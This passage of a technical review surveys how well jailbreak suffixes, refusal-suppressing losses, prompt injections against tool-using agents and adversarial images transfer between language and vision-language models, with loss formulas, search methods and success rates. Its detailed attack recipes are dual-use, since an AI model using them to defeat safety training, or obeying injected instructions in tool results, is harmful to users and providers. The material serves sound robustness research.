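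The test favoured the attacker in some ways. Meade and colleagues measured success on the same 25 requests they had used to build the suffixes, and they let each optimisation run for up to 24 hours. They drew the requests from a more varied selection of AdvBench because 25 of the original requests contained the word "bomb".

Even so, the mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-beta. Since the measure can't go below zero, none of the suffixes helped on those models. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B, and those built only on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. But they did not transfer to OpenChat-3.5, which is a model of the same kind.

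Most of the resistant models were Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety. In this method, a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven models had learned mainly by imitating example answers. The journal version of the paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), reports mean gains close to zero on all six preference-trained models. It also reports similarly poor transfer to them with two other attacks, BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, and a genetic algorithm that shares the name AutoDAN with the gradient-based attack described earlier.

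But preference optimisation may not be the cause. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by imitation and the other by preference optimisation, and GCG broke both about equally easily. They suggest the small size of the model or the amount of data may explain the similar results.

They also fine-tuned a base model on Llama 2's answers. Without an attack, this copy refused almost as consistently as Llama 2 and gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests on average. But GCG run directly on the copy gained at least 40 points within 100 steps, compared with none on the original. Fine-tuning on a model's answers can therefore reproduce its refusals without reproducing its resistance to suffixes.

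### Why the two papers disagree

Meade and colleagues say their results do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They reran part of the original experiment with 500 steps, 388 new requests, the phrase list and the best of three suffixes. Their success rates were similar to the original ones on Vicuna, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, but they found no transfer to Llama 2. They conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from the wider range of models they tested.

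The abstract of the original paper lists Llama 2 among the models the transferred suffix worked on, but Meade and colleagues point out that the paper reports no transfer rate for it. Robey and colleagues found that attacks did not transfer between Llama 2 and Vicuna in either direction.

Some of the difference may come from reporting the best suffix instead of the average. When Meade and colleagues optimised three universal suffixes directly on Llama 2 7B, the best succeeded on 59.7% of new requests and the average was 38.0%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for a single suffix. On Vicuna, the best of three succeeded on 93.3% and the average was 75.8%. All of these figures use the phrase list. The best suffix matters to an attacker who can test many, but reporting only that result doesn't show how often GCG finds a suffix that good.

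One weakness of the retest is that its long optimisation runs may have lowered the gains. They averaged about 1,730 steps, more than three times as many as the original runs, and Zou and colleagues had seen transfer fall during long runs. Run length can't be the whole explanation, because the 500-step rerun also failed on Llama 2.

GCG also performed poorly on the preference-trained models even with direct access to them. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack's success rate on that model by an average of four percentage points, or one request in 25. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both sizes of Llama 2 got no harmful answer from either. When a suffix fails on the model it was optimised on, testing it on other models gives little evidence about whether a better suffix would transfer.

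Meade and colleagues say they do not rule out transferable suffixes for these models. They conclude that GCG does not find them reliably (in most runs), and that the suffixes it finds do not transfer consistently (to most other models). This refutes the idea that one suffix will usually work everywhere, but a single suffix that does transfer could still matter to a provider.

Among the closed models, the suffixes again transferred to GPT-3.5 but showed little transfer to GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 reproduction used the phrase list, so the exact amount of transfer is uncertain. GPT-3.5 is still an exception to the pattern among the open-weight models, since OpenAI had trained it with human preferences and it remained vulnerable.

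### GPT-4 and the possibility of silent patches

Robey and colleagues already had trouble with GPT-4 about two months after the original paper appeared. They optimised their own suffixes on Vicuna and Llama 2, sent them to the same five closed models and applied the original scoring rule.

| Source and test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Zou and colleagues | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
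| Vicuna, Robey and colleagues | 28.7% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 2, Robey and colleagues | 16.6% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 27.9% |

The rate on GPT-4 was a sixth of the original and lower than the 8.0% that Zou and colleagues had recorded without any suffix, so the suffixes may have added nothing. For PaLM 2, the paper's text says that the original rate could not be fully reproduced, but its table caption says that the two rates loosely match. The gap is small enough that a different suffix or number of sampled answers could explain it.

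Robey and colleagues think it most plausible that OpenAI and Google had changed their systems to make the suffixes less effective. The timing fits, because Zou and colleagues had shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected that their examples "will likely cease to function". A provider can retrain its model or add a filter without telling anyone, so a failed retest on a closed model does not show that the original result was wrong.

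Blocking the published suffixes would not explain the drop, though, because the retest used new ones. A filter that rejected gibberish across OpenAI's whole service should have protected both GPT models, but the rate on GPT-3.5 fell only from 34.3% to 28.7%. If OpenAI did make a change, it was probably specific to GPT-4, and it could have been an ordinary update rather than a response to the attack.

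Differences between the experiments could also have contributed. Robey and colleagues ran a single trial because OpenAI limited how much they could query its models, while the original Vicuna figures are for the better of two suffixes. Robey and colleagues also used Vicuna 1.5, which came out shortly after the original paper.

Meade and colleagues concentrated on open-weight models partly because they could not tell whether OpenAI had patched its models, or what filters and hidden instructions it had added. Nobody can silently patch a downloaded copy of Llama 2, so the lack of transfer to that model needs another explanation.

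Other tests showed the same gap between the two GPT models. Robey and colleagues also ran GCG's prompts on a standard set of 100 harmful requests, and they succeeded on 34% with GPT-3.5 and 1% with GPT-4. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared GCG with PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to write readable prompts against another. The prompts PAIR developed against Vicuna transferred better than GCG's to every target except GPT-3.5.

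Later versions of GPT-3.5 resisted single suffixes better, but not large numbers of them. *AmpleGCG* (2024) found that standard GCG succeeded on 6% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 12% to the January 2024 version, and none to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. With enough suffixes from the paper's generator, a language model trained to produce them in bulk, the success rate on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 reached 98%. GPT-4 was much harder to break this way. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) found that 200 suffixes from the same generator succeeded on only 6% of requests to the June 2023 version.

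## Suffix transfer tests on models of 2025 and 2026

In the 2023 and 2024 tests, suffixes built on open-weight models often worked on GPT-3.5 but seldom on GPT-4. Later papers differ on whether better attacks have changed that. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single suffix built on a small Llama model jailbroke GPT-4o on 76% of requests, o3-mini on 66% and o1-preview on 48%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that strings built with GCG worked on GPT-5 less than 2% of the time.

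These results conflict less than they seem to, because the high rates come from a search that starts with a human-written jailbreak and doesn't use gradients to choose tokens. Plain GCG did almost as badly on GPT-4o as it later did on GPT-5.

### Suppressing the refusal signal

Huang and colleagues call their attack IRIS. It builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a chat model's refusals depend on a particular direction in its internal activations. To find the direction, the attacker averages the activations that harmful instructions produce, $\mu$, and subtracts the average for harmless ones, $\nu$:

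$$r = \mu - \nu.$$

An activation with a large component along $r$ usually leads to a refusal. SCAV, described earlier, can use a similar signal to shift the activations directly. IRIS instead looks for text that has the same effect, so the attacker needs the source model's activations but can send the result to any model. If $q$ is the request, $x$ the suffix, $y$ the target answer and $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction scaled to length one, the loss is

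$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid q \,\|\, x) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat{r}^\top h)^2.$$

The first term is GCG's usual loss. The second sums the refusal signal at the last input token across all layers. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and $\hat{r}$ is $(1, 0)$. An activation of $(3, 1)$ adds 9 to the sum, and a suffix that moves it to $(0.5, 1)$ cuts this to 0.25. The best $\beta$ was 0.75, which gives most of the weight to the refusal signal.

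Huang and colleagues also changed the target answer. They removed the refusal direction from the source model's activations, let the model answer the request, and used that answer instead of a stock opening such as "Sure, here is". On the source model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the attack's success rate from 50% to 58%.

Plain GCG succeeded on only 2% of requests to the same model. The IRIS suffixes also transferred to other open-weight models, with success rates of 82% on Vicuna and 90% on two versions of Mistral. Their success rate was only 8% on Llama 2, which had resisted transferred suffixes in earlier tests.

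### What the 76% measures

Huang and colleagues optimised 50 suffixes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each for a single AdvBench request. They chose the suffix that worked on the most requests in that set and tried it once on each of 50 new requests, with random sampling turned off. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The 76% success rate on GPT-4o is therefore 38 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 86%.

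The paper is unclear about how much access to the target this selection requires. Under its definition, the best suffix is chosen separately for each pair of source and target, which would take 2,500 replies from every target. But its note on costs lists only 50 replies per target for the single-suffix test, which implies that the selection didn't involve the target. Needing 2,500 practice attempts would make the attack harder and give the provider a better chance of noticing it.

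The search method matters more, because the success rates of 76%, 66% and 48% all come from combining the IRIS loss with the genetic version of AutoDAN. That search starts from a readable prompt written by a person, and Huang and colleagues describe it as only partly automatic. With GCG as the search method, IRIS succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4o, 30% to GPT-4 and 86% to GPT-3.5. Plain GCG succeeded on 2%, 0% and 20% on the same models. The refusal term helped the gradient-based search considerably, but the 22% is the right figure for comparison with other gradient-based attacks on GPT-4o.

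Huang and colleagues also tested the suffixes without the selection step, using each one only on the request it was made for. The GPT-4o results show how much the loss and the selection each contribute.

| Attack, built on Llama 3 | Each request's own suffix | Best single suffix | Any of 50 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| AutoDAN, genetic version | 2% | 56% | 70% |
| SCAV, text version | 6% | 60% | 92% |
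| IRIS with AutoDAN | 54% | 76% | 86% |

AutoDAN's success rate rose from 2% to 56% when Huang and colleagues chose the best of its 50 suffixes. Adding the IRIS loss without any selection raised it from 2% to 54%, and doing both raised it to 76%. If an attacker can try all 50 suffixes on every request, SCAV does slightly better than IRIS, so the main benefit of IRIS is that a single suffix works on more requests.

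Oddly, a suffix made for one request worked better on others than the suffixes made for them. This also happened without transfer. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests with suffixes tailored to each request and 88% with the best single suffix. GCG must have missed suffixes that would have worked, as in Zou and colleagues' results on Llama 2. Repeated runs on the same request also produced suffixes of very different quality. Huang and colleagues found that some requests produce better suffixes than others, and they suspect that the usual loss predicts success poorly.

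They estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes made this way are universal and transferable. At 10%, a sample of three would contain at least one such suffix only 27% of the time. This might partly explain why Meade and colleagues found so little transfer, since they built three suffixes for each set of source models. But the estimate may not apply to their suffixes, because they optimised each one on 25 requests.

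Choosing the best suffix by its test results also overstates how well it works, unless the reported score comes from new requests. Of the suffixes GCG produced with Llama 3, the best one against GPT-3.5 worked on 50% of the original requests but only 20% of the new ones. Huang and colleagues' main results avoid this problem because they come from new requests.

The success rate on o1-mini depends heavily on how successes are counted. Huang and colleagues tested each of 50 suffixes with each of 50 requests, for a total of 2,500 prompts. An input filter blocked 1,023 prompts before they reached the model, the model refused 939, and 538 (22%) succeeded. The best single suffix worked on 54% of the requests, and at least one of the 50 suffixes worked on 88%.

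### Changing what GCG optimises for

Two other papers kept GCG's token-by-token search and changed its loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that the standard loss is too restrictive. If the target is "Sure, here is how to make an apple pie", a model that has stopped refusing might naturally begin with "To make an apple pie, you need", but the loss penalises that opening. It also penalises small differences later in the target, such as a missing line break. The search therefore optimises for an exact wording from one model, which is unlikely to help on another model.

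Their "guiding" loss makes two changes. The prompt tells the model in plain words how to begin its answer, so the optimised tokens don't have to produce that wording by themselves. The loss then covers only the first $s$ tokens of the target $a$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{s} \log p(a_i \mid \text{prompt}, a_{1:i-1}).$$

Yang and colleagues set $s$ to 2 in the main experiments. They placed 100 optimised tokens before the request because the short loss worked less well with a suffix. They optimised the tokens on 20 HarmBench requests, tested them on the standard set of 200 and averaged the results over three runs.

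With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source, average attack success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Five of the seven were open-weight models, and most of the improvement came from the weaker ones. Success rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna and from 31.5% to 87.5% on Qwen2-7B, but reached only 10.7% on Gemma and 21.0% on Llama 2.

Most of the gain came from the plain-language instruction. With that change alone, the average was 44.8%. Shortening the loss without giving the instruction lowered the average to 14.1%. The main comparison doesn't include the instruction without the optimised tokens, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect came from an ordinary text edit. In Zou and colleagues' 2023 test, a similar instruction alone raised GPT-4's rate slightly.

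Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, address a different failure, in which the model produces the target opening and then refuses anyway. The first stage of their attack adds a penalty for that. If $T$ is the target opening and $R$ a typical refusal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log p(T \mid q \,\|\, x) + \alpha \log p(R \mid q \,\|\, x \,\|\, T).$$

Lowering this loss makes the opening more likely and a refusal after it less likely. Once the opening appears, the second stage penalises whatever the model currently writes next, on the assumption that this text is harmless. The search then moves to other continuations.

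TAO-Attack also changes how GCG shortlists tokens. GCG ranks them by the predicted drop in the loss, which favours distant tokens. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$. A token at $(3, 4)$ has a predicted drop of 3 and a token at $(2, 0)$ a drop of 2, so GCG ranks the first higher, although the move to it is mostly sideways. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens whose direction best matches the gradient, then accounts for the size of the step.

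TAO-Attack succeeded on every request against three older open-weight models. For the transfer test, Xu, Li and colleagues optimised one suffix on Vicuna using 25 requests, then tried it on a larger set that included those 25. An answer counted as a success only if it passed a check for refusal phrases, an evaluation by GPT-4 Turbo and a human review.

| Attack and source model | Closed target | Plain GCG | Changed loss |
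|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding loss, Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Guiding loss, Llama 3 | GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| TAO-Attack, Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 82% |
| TAO-Attack, Vicuna | GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 8% |
| TAO-Attack, Vicuna | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4% | 6% |
| TAO-Attack, Vicuna | Gemini 2 Flash | 0% | 4% |

Both attacks made large gains on GPT-3.5 and small gains on the other models. On Gemini 2 Flash, an earlier variant of GCG also reached 4%. These papers appeared in 2025 and 2026, but their closed targets are older, and GPT-3.5 had been an easy target since 2023. A high average or a single large gain in this literature may therefore be weak evidence that attacks transfer to newer closed models.

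### Injections against agents that use tools

Hofer and colleagues tested newer models on a different task, prompt injection against agents. Agents are language models that can use software tools, for example to read a calendar or send an email. In one test, the user asks who is coming to an event, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email somebody a greeting. The injection succeeds if the agent sends the email.

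The tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. After each run, a program checks the state of the environment, for example whether an email was sent to the right address, so an agent that only promises to send it doesn't count. Hofer and colleagues combined five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of the four areas, making 80 pairs.

They adapted GCG to this setting by putting 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. In a smaller test on office tasks, this succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 3% when all 30 tokens came after the instruction. They used a sentence such as "I will email the text" as the target because aiming for the exact computer-readable command worked less well. They also rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back, so tokenisation on the source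 model can't explain the failures.

The transfer test used injections optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and included only task pairs on which GCG had worked at least some of the time. A single-task injection is made for one known situation, while a universal one has to work across many.

| Target | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
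| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | below 2% | below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | below 2% | below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

In the main experiment, which covered all 80 task pairs, the transferred injections succeeded on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. The transfer test favored the attacker by excluding pairs on which GCG had failed completely on the source model, but the success rate on GPT-5 was still below 2%.

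Size alone can't explain the pattern, since Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model and the universal attack still worked on it 29.6% of the time. Some of the success within the Qwen family may not come from the optimised tokens, because every injection also contains the attacker's instruction in ordinary English. On Qwen3-4B, that instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in messaging tasks and 20% in banking tasks. The plain instruction may also explain some of the 7.7% on Gemini. That figure also comes from only four universal injections, one per optimisation run, so a single injection could account for most of it.

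The experiment used plain GCG on one small source model. Hofer and colleagues note that optimising on several models at once might improve transfer. They didn't try the IRIS loss or the guiding loss either.

### Injections written by another model

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an extension of PAIR that also needs only black-box access. An attacker model writes several injections, the target responds to each, and a third model scores the responses from 1 to 10. TAP keeps the most promising injections, the attacker model writes variations on them, and the process repeats. GPT-5 was the attacker model in the main experiment.

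On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and universal GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had access to the model's gradients. Single-task rates were similar, at 44.6% and 23.0%. A universal GCG run took about 21.9 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with 2.4 hours for TAP, although TAP's many calls to the attacker and scoring models add to its cost.

The gradients seem to have contributed little to the attack's success, which came from testing each candidate's true loss. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and left the rest of the search unchanged, the success rate on messaging and office tasks was about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient version.

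TAP's advantage over GCG depends heavily on the attacker model. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B dropped from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's. TAP's better result with the stronger attacker therefore shows that a strong language model writes better injections than GCG finds, but not that black-box search is better in general.

On GPT-5, universal TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time and single-task TAP 4.5%, compared with less than 1% for GCG. The comparison is uneven because TAP could query GPT-5 and use its replies to refine the injections, whereas the GCG injections were transferred unchanged from Qwen3-4B. Although universal TAP's average success rate was low, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs across four independent optimisation runs.

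The injections that worked also differed between the two models. On Qwen3-4B, text presented as an urgent order from an administrator often succeeded on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and was more likely to follow text that looked like a normal part of the document or the user's task. It also often asked for more details instead of acting, which was enough to make an attack fail.

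### What could reconcile the results

Plain GCG gives fairly consistent results across the papers. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-4o, 0% of those to GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2 Flash, and less than 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On o3-mini, all 2,500 combinations of suffix and request failed. The difference in results is therefore between plain GCG and IRIS, especially the version of IRIS that starts from a human-written prompt. Hofer and colleagues never tested that attack, so their results don't contradict Huang and colleagues'.

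The same attack might give different results on the two tasks. IRIS works by suppressing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In the agent tests, the injected action may be as harmless as sending a greeting, and the agent usually fails to carry it out because it is working on the user's task, so there may be no refusal signal to suppress. Other suffixes can apparently work in AgentDojo, since Hofer and colleagues cite a 2026 attack called AutoInject that achieved high success rates on several frontier models there. But AutoInject trains a model by reinforcement learning to write its suffixes, so its success isn't evidence that GCG works.

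The choice of requests also has a large effect within a single kind of task. Yang and colleagues used the same optimised prompts on three sets of harmful requests. GPT-4's failure rate was 13.5% on HarmBench, 15.4% on a set of real-world attack questions and 59.4% on AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies. Plain GCG also did much better on AIR-Bench, at 28.1%, so its requests are probably easier. A 40-point difference between papers could therefore come from the requests alone.

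Scoring can produce a gap of similar size. Hofer and colleagues compared the verdicts of TAP's scoring model with the environment's actual state. The scoring model's accuracy figures imply that it counted about 20% of injections against GPT-5 as successful when only about 6% had worked. Against Qwen3-4B, it counted nearly all of them as successful when about half had worked. The scoring model was instructed to reward partial progress, so it was more generous than an ordinary judge, but an agent can easily agree to an action and then fail to complete it. For a jailbreak, which needs only text, the judge has to decide whether that text is harmful.

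Huang and colleagues believe their figures are lower bounds because Llama Guard 2 misses some harmful answers. But this type of classifier can also overstate success. One sample answer in their paper is about a different subject from the request printed with it, though that may be an editing mistake. When they tested IRIS on HarmBench, its success rate on GPT-4o was 44% when scored by Llama Guard 2 and 56% when scored by HarmBench's own classifier. Both rates are well below 76%, but a single suffix still succeeded often on requests from an unfamiliar collection.

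Filters probably affected the results, but it is hard to judge in which direction. The filter on o1-mini blocked 41% of the IRIS prompts in the full test but only two of the 50 that used the best suffix. The 54% success rate therefore applies to the model and filter together, and it might have been slightly higher without the filter. A filter that looks for unreadable text would stop GCG's strings more often than AutoDAN's sentences, which could widen the gap between the two methods on any closed service.

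Newer models may be more robust, but these experiments can't establish that, because Huang and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues tested no closed model in common. IRIS succeeded on 52% of requests to GPT-4, 76% to GPT-4o, 48% to o1-preview and 66% to o3-mini, so its success rate did not fall steadily across OpenAI's later models. The newest closed models in the four papers are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Only Hofer and colleagues tested them, and their transferred strings came from plain GCG run on one four-billion-parameter model. Testing IRIS on the same three models, with ordinary jailbreak requests and both search methods, would show whether the apparent gain in robustness comes from the models or only from the choice of attack.

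## Image attacks on vision-language models

Closed services don't accept soft prompts, but most accept images, whose pixel values are almost continuous. Each pixel has three colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and few people would notice a change of one level. An attacker can therefore optimise the pixels by gradient descent, round the values to whole numbers with little effect on the attack, and upload the image.

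An image attack on a closed model still depends on transfer, and the evidence on transfer looks contradictory. Images that jailbreak one open-weight vision-language model (VLM) almost never jailbreak another, but images optimised on open-weight models have made GPT-4o describe the wrong thing in more than 90% of tests.

### From pixels to the language model

Most open-weight VLMs combine an image encoder with an ordinary language model, and the two were trained separately. The encoder is often a version of CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions to produce similar vectors for a photograph of a pie and the words "a photo of a pie". A common version cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and produces a vector for each, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 vectors. A small connecting network, the *adapter*, converts these vectors to the length of the language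 model's token embeddings. The language model processes them together with the embeddings of the user's text.

Let $V$ be the encoder, $A$ the adapter and $x$ the picture, so that the language model receives the vectors $z = A(V(x))$. If $q$ is the user's request and $y$ the answer the attacker wants, the loss is $-\log p(y \mid q, z)$, as in the text attacks. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

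$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J_V^\top J_A^\top \nabla_z \mathcal{L},$$

where $J_V$ and $J_A$ contain the derivatives of the encoder and the adapter. Suppose the picture is a single pixel with the value 1, the encoder doubles it, the adapter triples the result and the loss is $(z-12)^2$. Then $z$ is 6 and the loss is 36. The derivative with respect to $z$ is −12, which becomes −36 after passing back through the adapter and −72 after the encoder. A brighter pixel should therefore lower the loss, and raising it to 1.1 does lower it, to 29.16.

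An image acts on the language model much like a soft prompt, except that the attacker can reach only the vectors that some image produces. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats an image as a change to the model's internal representations rather than as ordinary input data.

The first attacks of this kind on chatbots date from 2023. Carlini and colleagues' pictures succeeded every time on the VLMs they attacked. Qi and colleagues (2023) and Bailey and colleagues (2023) also steered open-weight VLMs with optimised pictures, but found little transfer to other models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that Qi and colleagues' pictures made other models' output more toxic without fully jailbreaking them. Bailey and colleagues tested transfer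 for a goal other than jailbreaking, and their attack did not transfer even when they optimised a picture on two VLMs at once.

### More than forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open-weight VLMs, 18 of which they had newly trained. The models combined several image encoders with language models from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The researchers optimised each picture to make the attacked models give harmful answers to a whole set of requests:

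$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k}\log p_k\left(y_n \mid q_n, x\right).$$

Here $q_n$ is a request, $y_n$ is a harmful answer to it, and $p_k$ is the probability that attacked model $k$ assigns to that answer. Claude 3 Opus then scored the models' actual answers for harmfulness and helpfulness, so an answer that agreed to help but said nothing useful would score poorly.

Researchers optimised images to jailbreak 30 VLMs, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None jailbroke any other model, even when the source and target shared an image encoder or a language model. Changing the starting image, or switching among three sets of requests and answers, made no difference.

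Attacking several models together is a standard way to improve transfer, and Zou and colleagues did this with their suffixes. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one picture for each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each picture worked on all eight models in its group, including on new requests, but failed on every model outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and running the optimisation for much longer did not improve transfer. The researchers suspect that a picture has so many adjustable values that eight models barely constrain it.

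The transferred pictures failed even on models that were already fairly willing to give harmful answers, so strong refusals don't explain the failures. In two of the later experiments, the targets scored about 15% and 30% with an unoptimised picture. Schaeffer and colleagues note that building a VLM can accidentally remove some of the language model's safety training.

### When the target is almost the same model

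Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only when the source and target models were nearly identical. Their four VLMs started from the same encoder, the same language model and the same random initial adapter weights. One was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus additional data. An image optimised on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.

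The other partial success was transfer between training stages of one model. An image made to attack a VLM after one pass through its training data was tested on the same VLM after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The image became less effective at each later stage. After three passes it had lost most of its effect, scoring about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

A third pair of VLMs showed no transfer, although they also had the same starting values. The developers trained one model's adapter and language model together. They trained the other model's adapter alone first and then both parts together, so its adapter had already changed when its language model began to change. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong hint that transfer depends on how the adapter feeds the encoder's output into the language model.

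They also tested whether optimising images on more closely related models would improve transfer. They took nine VLMs that each differed from a common reference model in at most one detail of training, chose one as the target, and optimised images on one, two or all eight of the others. Success rose with the number of source models and came close to the maximum with eight. The exception was again the model with the separately trained adapter, on which even images optimised on all eight others had no effect.

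An attacker could therefore jailbreak a VLM without its weights by using eight near-copies of it. For GPT, Claude or Gemini, the near-copies are the developer's earlier checkpoints and variants, which outsiders cannot download. The result matters more for an open-weight VLM that a company has fine-tuned and serves privately, since the attacker could train relatives of it from the public version. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test that case, and the effect of even a little extra training suggests the attack might weaken quickly.

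They avoid claiming that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist. They tested only open-weight models and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated optimisers. When a weak search method fails, that is little evidence that no attack exists, as ARCA's failures on Vicuna had shown for text. But this method succeeded on every model it attacked directly, so its failures were specific to transfer.

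### Models that turn pictures into tokens

Some VLMs, called *fusion models*, have no adapter. They convert text and images into tokens from one shared vocabulary, and their developers train them on both from the start. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) say that the leading closed models are moving towards this design, so testing only adapter models might miss something important. They attacked Chameleon, an open-weight fusion model from Meta.

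Chameleon encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list. This makes images hard to attack for the same reason as text. If the list contained only 0 and 1, for example, 0.30 and 0.31 would both become 0, so a small change to the pixels would have no effect on the rest of the computation. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction in which to change the pixels.

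Rando and colleagues trained a small network, the *tokenizer shortcut*, to imitate this step with a smooth function. One version produces embeddings directly. The other produces a probability for each token, much like the relaxed attacks on text, and feeds the model the corresponding mixture of embeddings. At first, the probability version put nearly all the weight on one token, so the gradient for every other token vanished. Spreading the probabilities more evenly raised the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 71.3%, but spreading them further lowered it.

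With the shortcut in place and a separate picture for each request, the embedding version succeeded on 70.0% of requests and the probability version on 71.3%. When the researchers removed the shortcut and gave the pictures to the ordinary Chameleon model, the embedding version's rate fell to zero and the probability version's to 47.5%. The 47.5% is therefore the fairer estimate of what a user could achieve by uploading a picture. The paper's headline figure, 72.5% for a single picture on new requests, comes from the embedding version and presumably also depends on the shortcut.

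GCG succeeded on 63.8% of the same requests. Rando and colleagues report that the pictures needed about a third of GCG's computation, although by their own estimates the ratio was nearer to two-fifths. Either figure is a far smaller advantage over text than the four orders of magnitude that Schwinn and colleagues reported for soft prompts. Rando and colleagues ran GCG for up to 200 steps and the image attack for up to 500, but successful attacks of both kinds took around 100. The embedding version's success rate also depended heavily on the target answer, rising from 18.8% for "Sure" alone to 70.0% for a longer opening that repeated the request.

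The pictures that Rando and colleagues optimised on the seven-billion-parameter Chameleon did not transfer. On the 30-billion version, they succeeded on none of 80 requests. On LLaVA 1.6, an adapter model, they succeeded on 10.0%, only one request more than the 8.8% that succeeded with no attack. The embedding version's failures are weak evidence, because its pictures had already failed on their source model without the shortcut. The probability version is a better test, because nearly half of its pictures for individual requests had worked on the unmodified source model. Its pictures failed to transfer just as completely. The best of three GCG suffixes from the same source model succeeded on 41.3% of requests on LLaVA, though another did no better than no attack.

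### Making a closed model describe the wrong picture

A different group of papers reports high transfer to GPT and Gemini. The attacker in these papers wants the model to misdescribe a picture rather than give a forbidden answer. For example, a slight alteration to a photograph of an apple pie might make the model describe it as a bicycle.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, built such pictures with three open versions of CLIP and no language model at all. They chose an ordinary picture $x$ and a target picture $t$, then looked for a small change $\delta$ that would make the encoders produce similar vectors for both:

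$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\left(f_j(\mathrm{crop}(x+\delta)),\; f_j(\mathrm{crop}(t))\right).$$

Here $f_j$ is one of the encoders, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At each of 300 steps, the attack cuts out a random region covering at least half of the picture, enlarges it to full size and shifts every pixel value in the direction that makes the region's vector more like the target's. The main innovation is the random regions. Because any large part of the picture has to resemble the target, the attack cannot rely on one pattern spread over the whole image.

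Without the cropping, the attack produced vectors even closer to the target's on the source encoders but transferred worst of all the versions Li and colleagues compared. With GCG, transfer similarly fell late in a run while the loss on the source models was still low. Using three encoders also helped, as success fell by about 40% with only one.

Li and colleagues asked the closed model to caption both the altered picture and the target. Another model scored how similar the two captions were, and any score above 0.3 counted as a successful attack. They ran the test on 100 pictures with three limits on how much any colour value could change.

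| Largest change, out of 255 levels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
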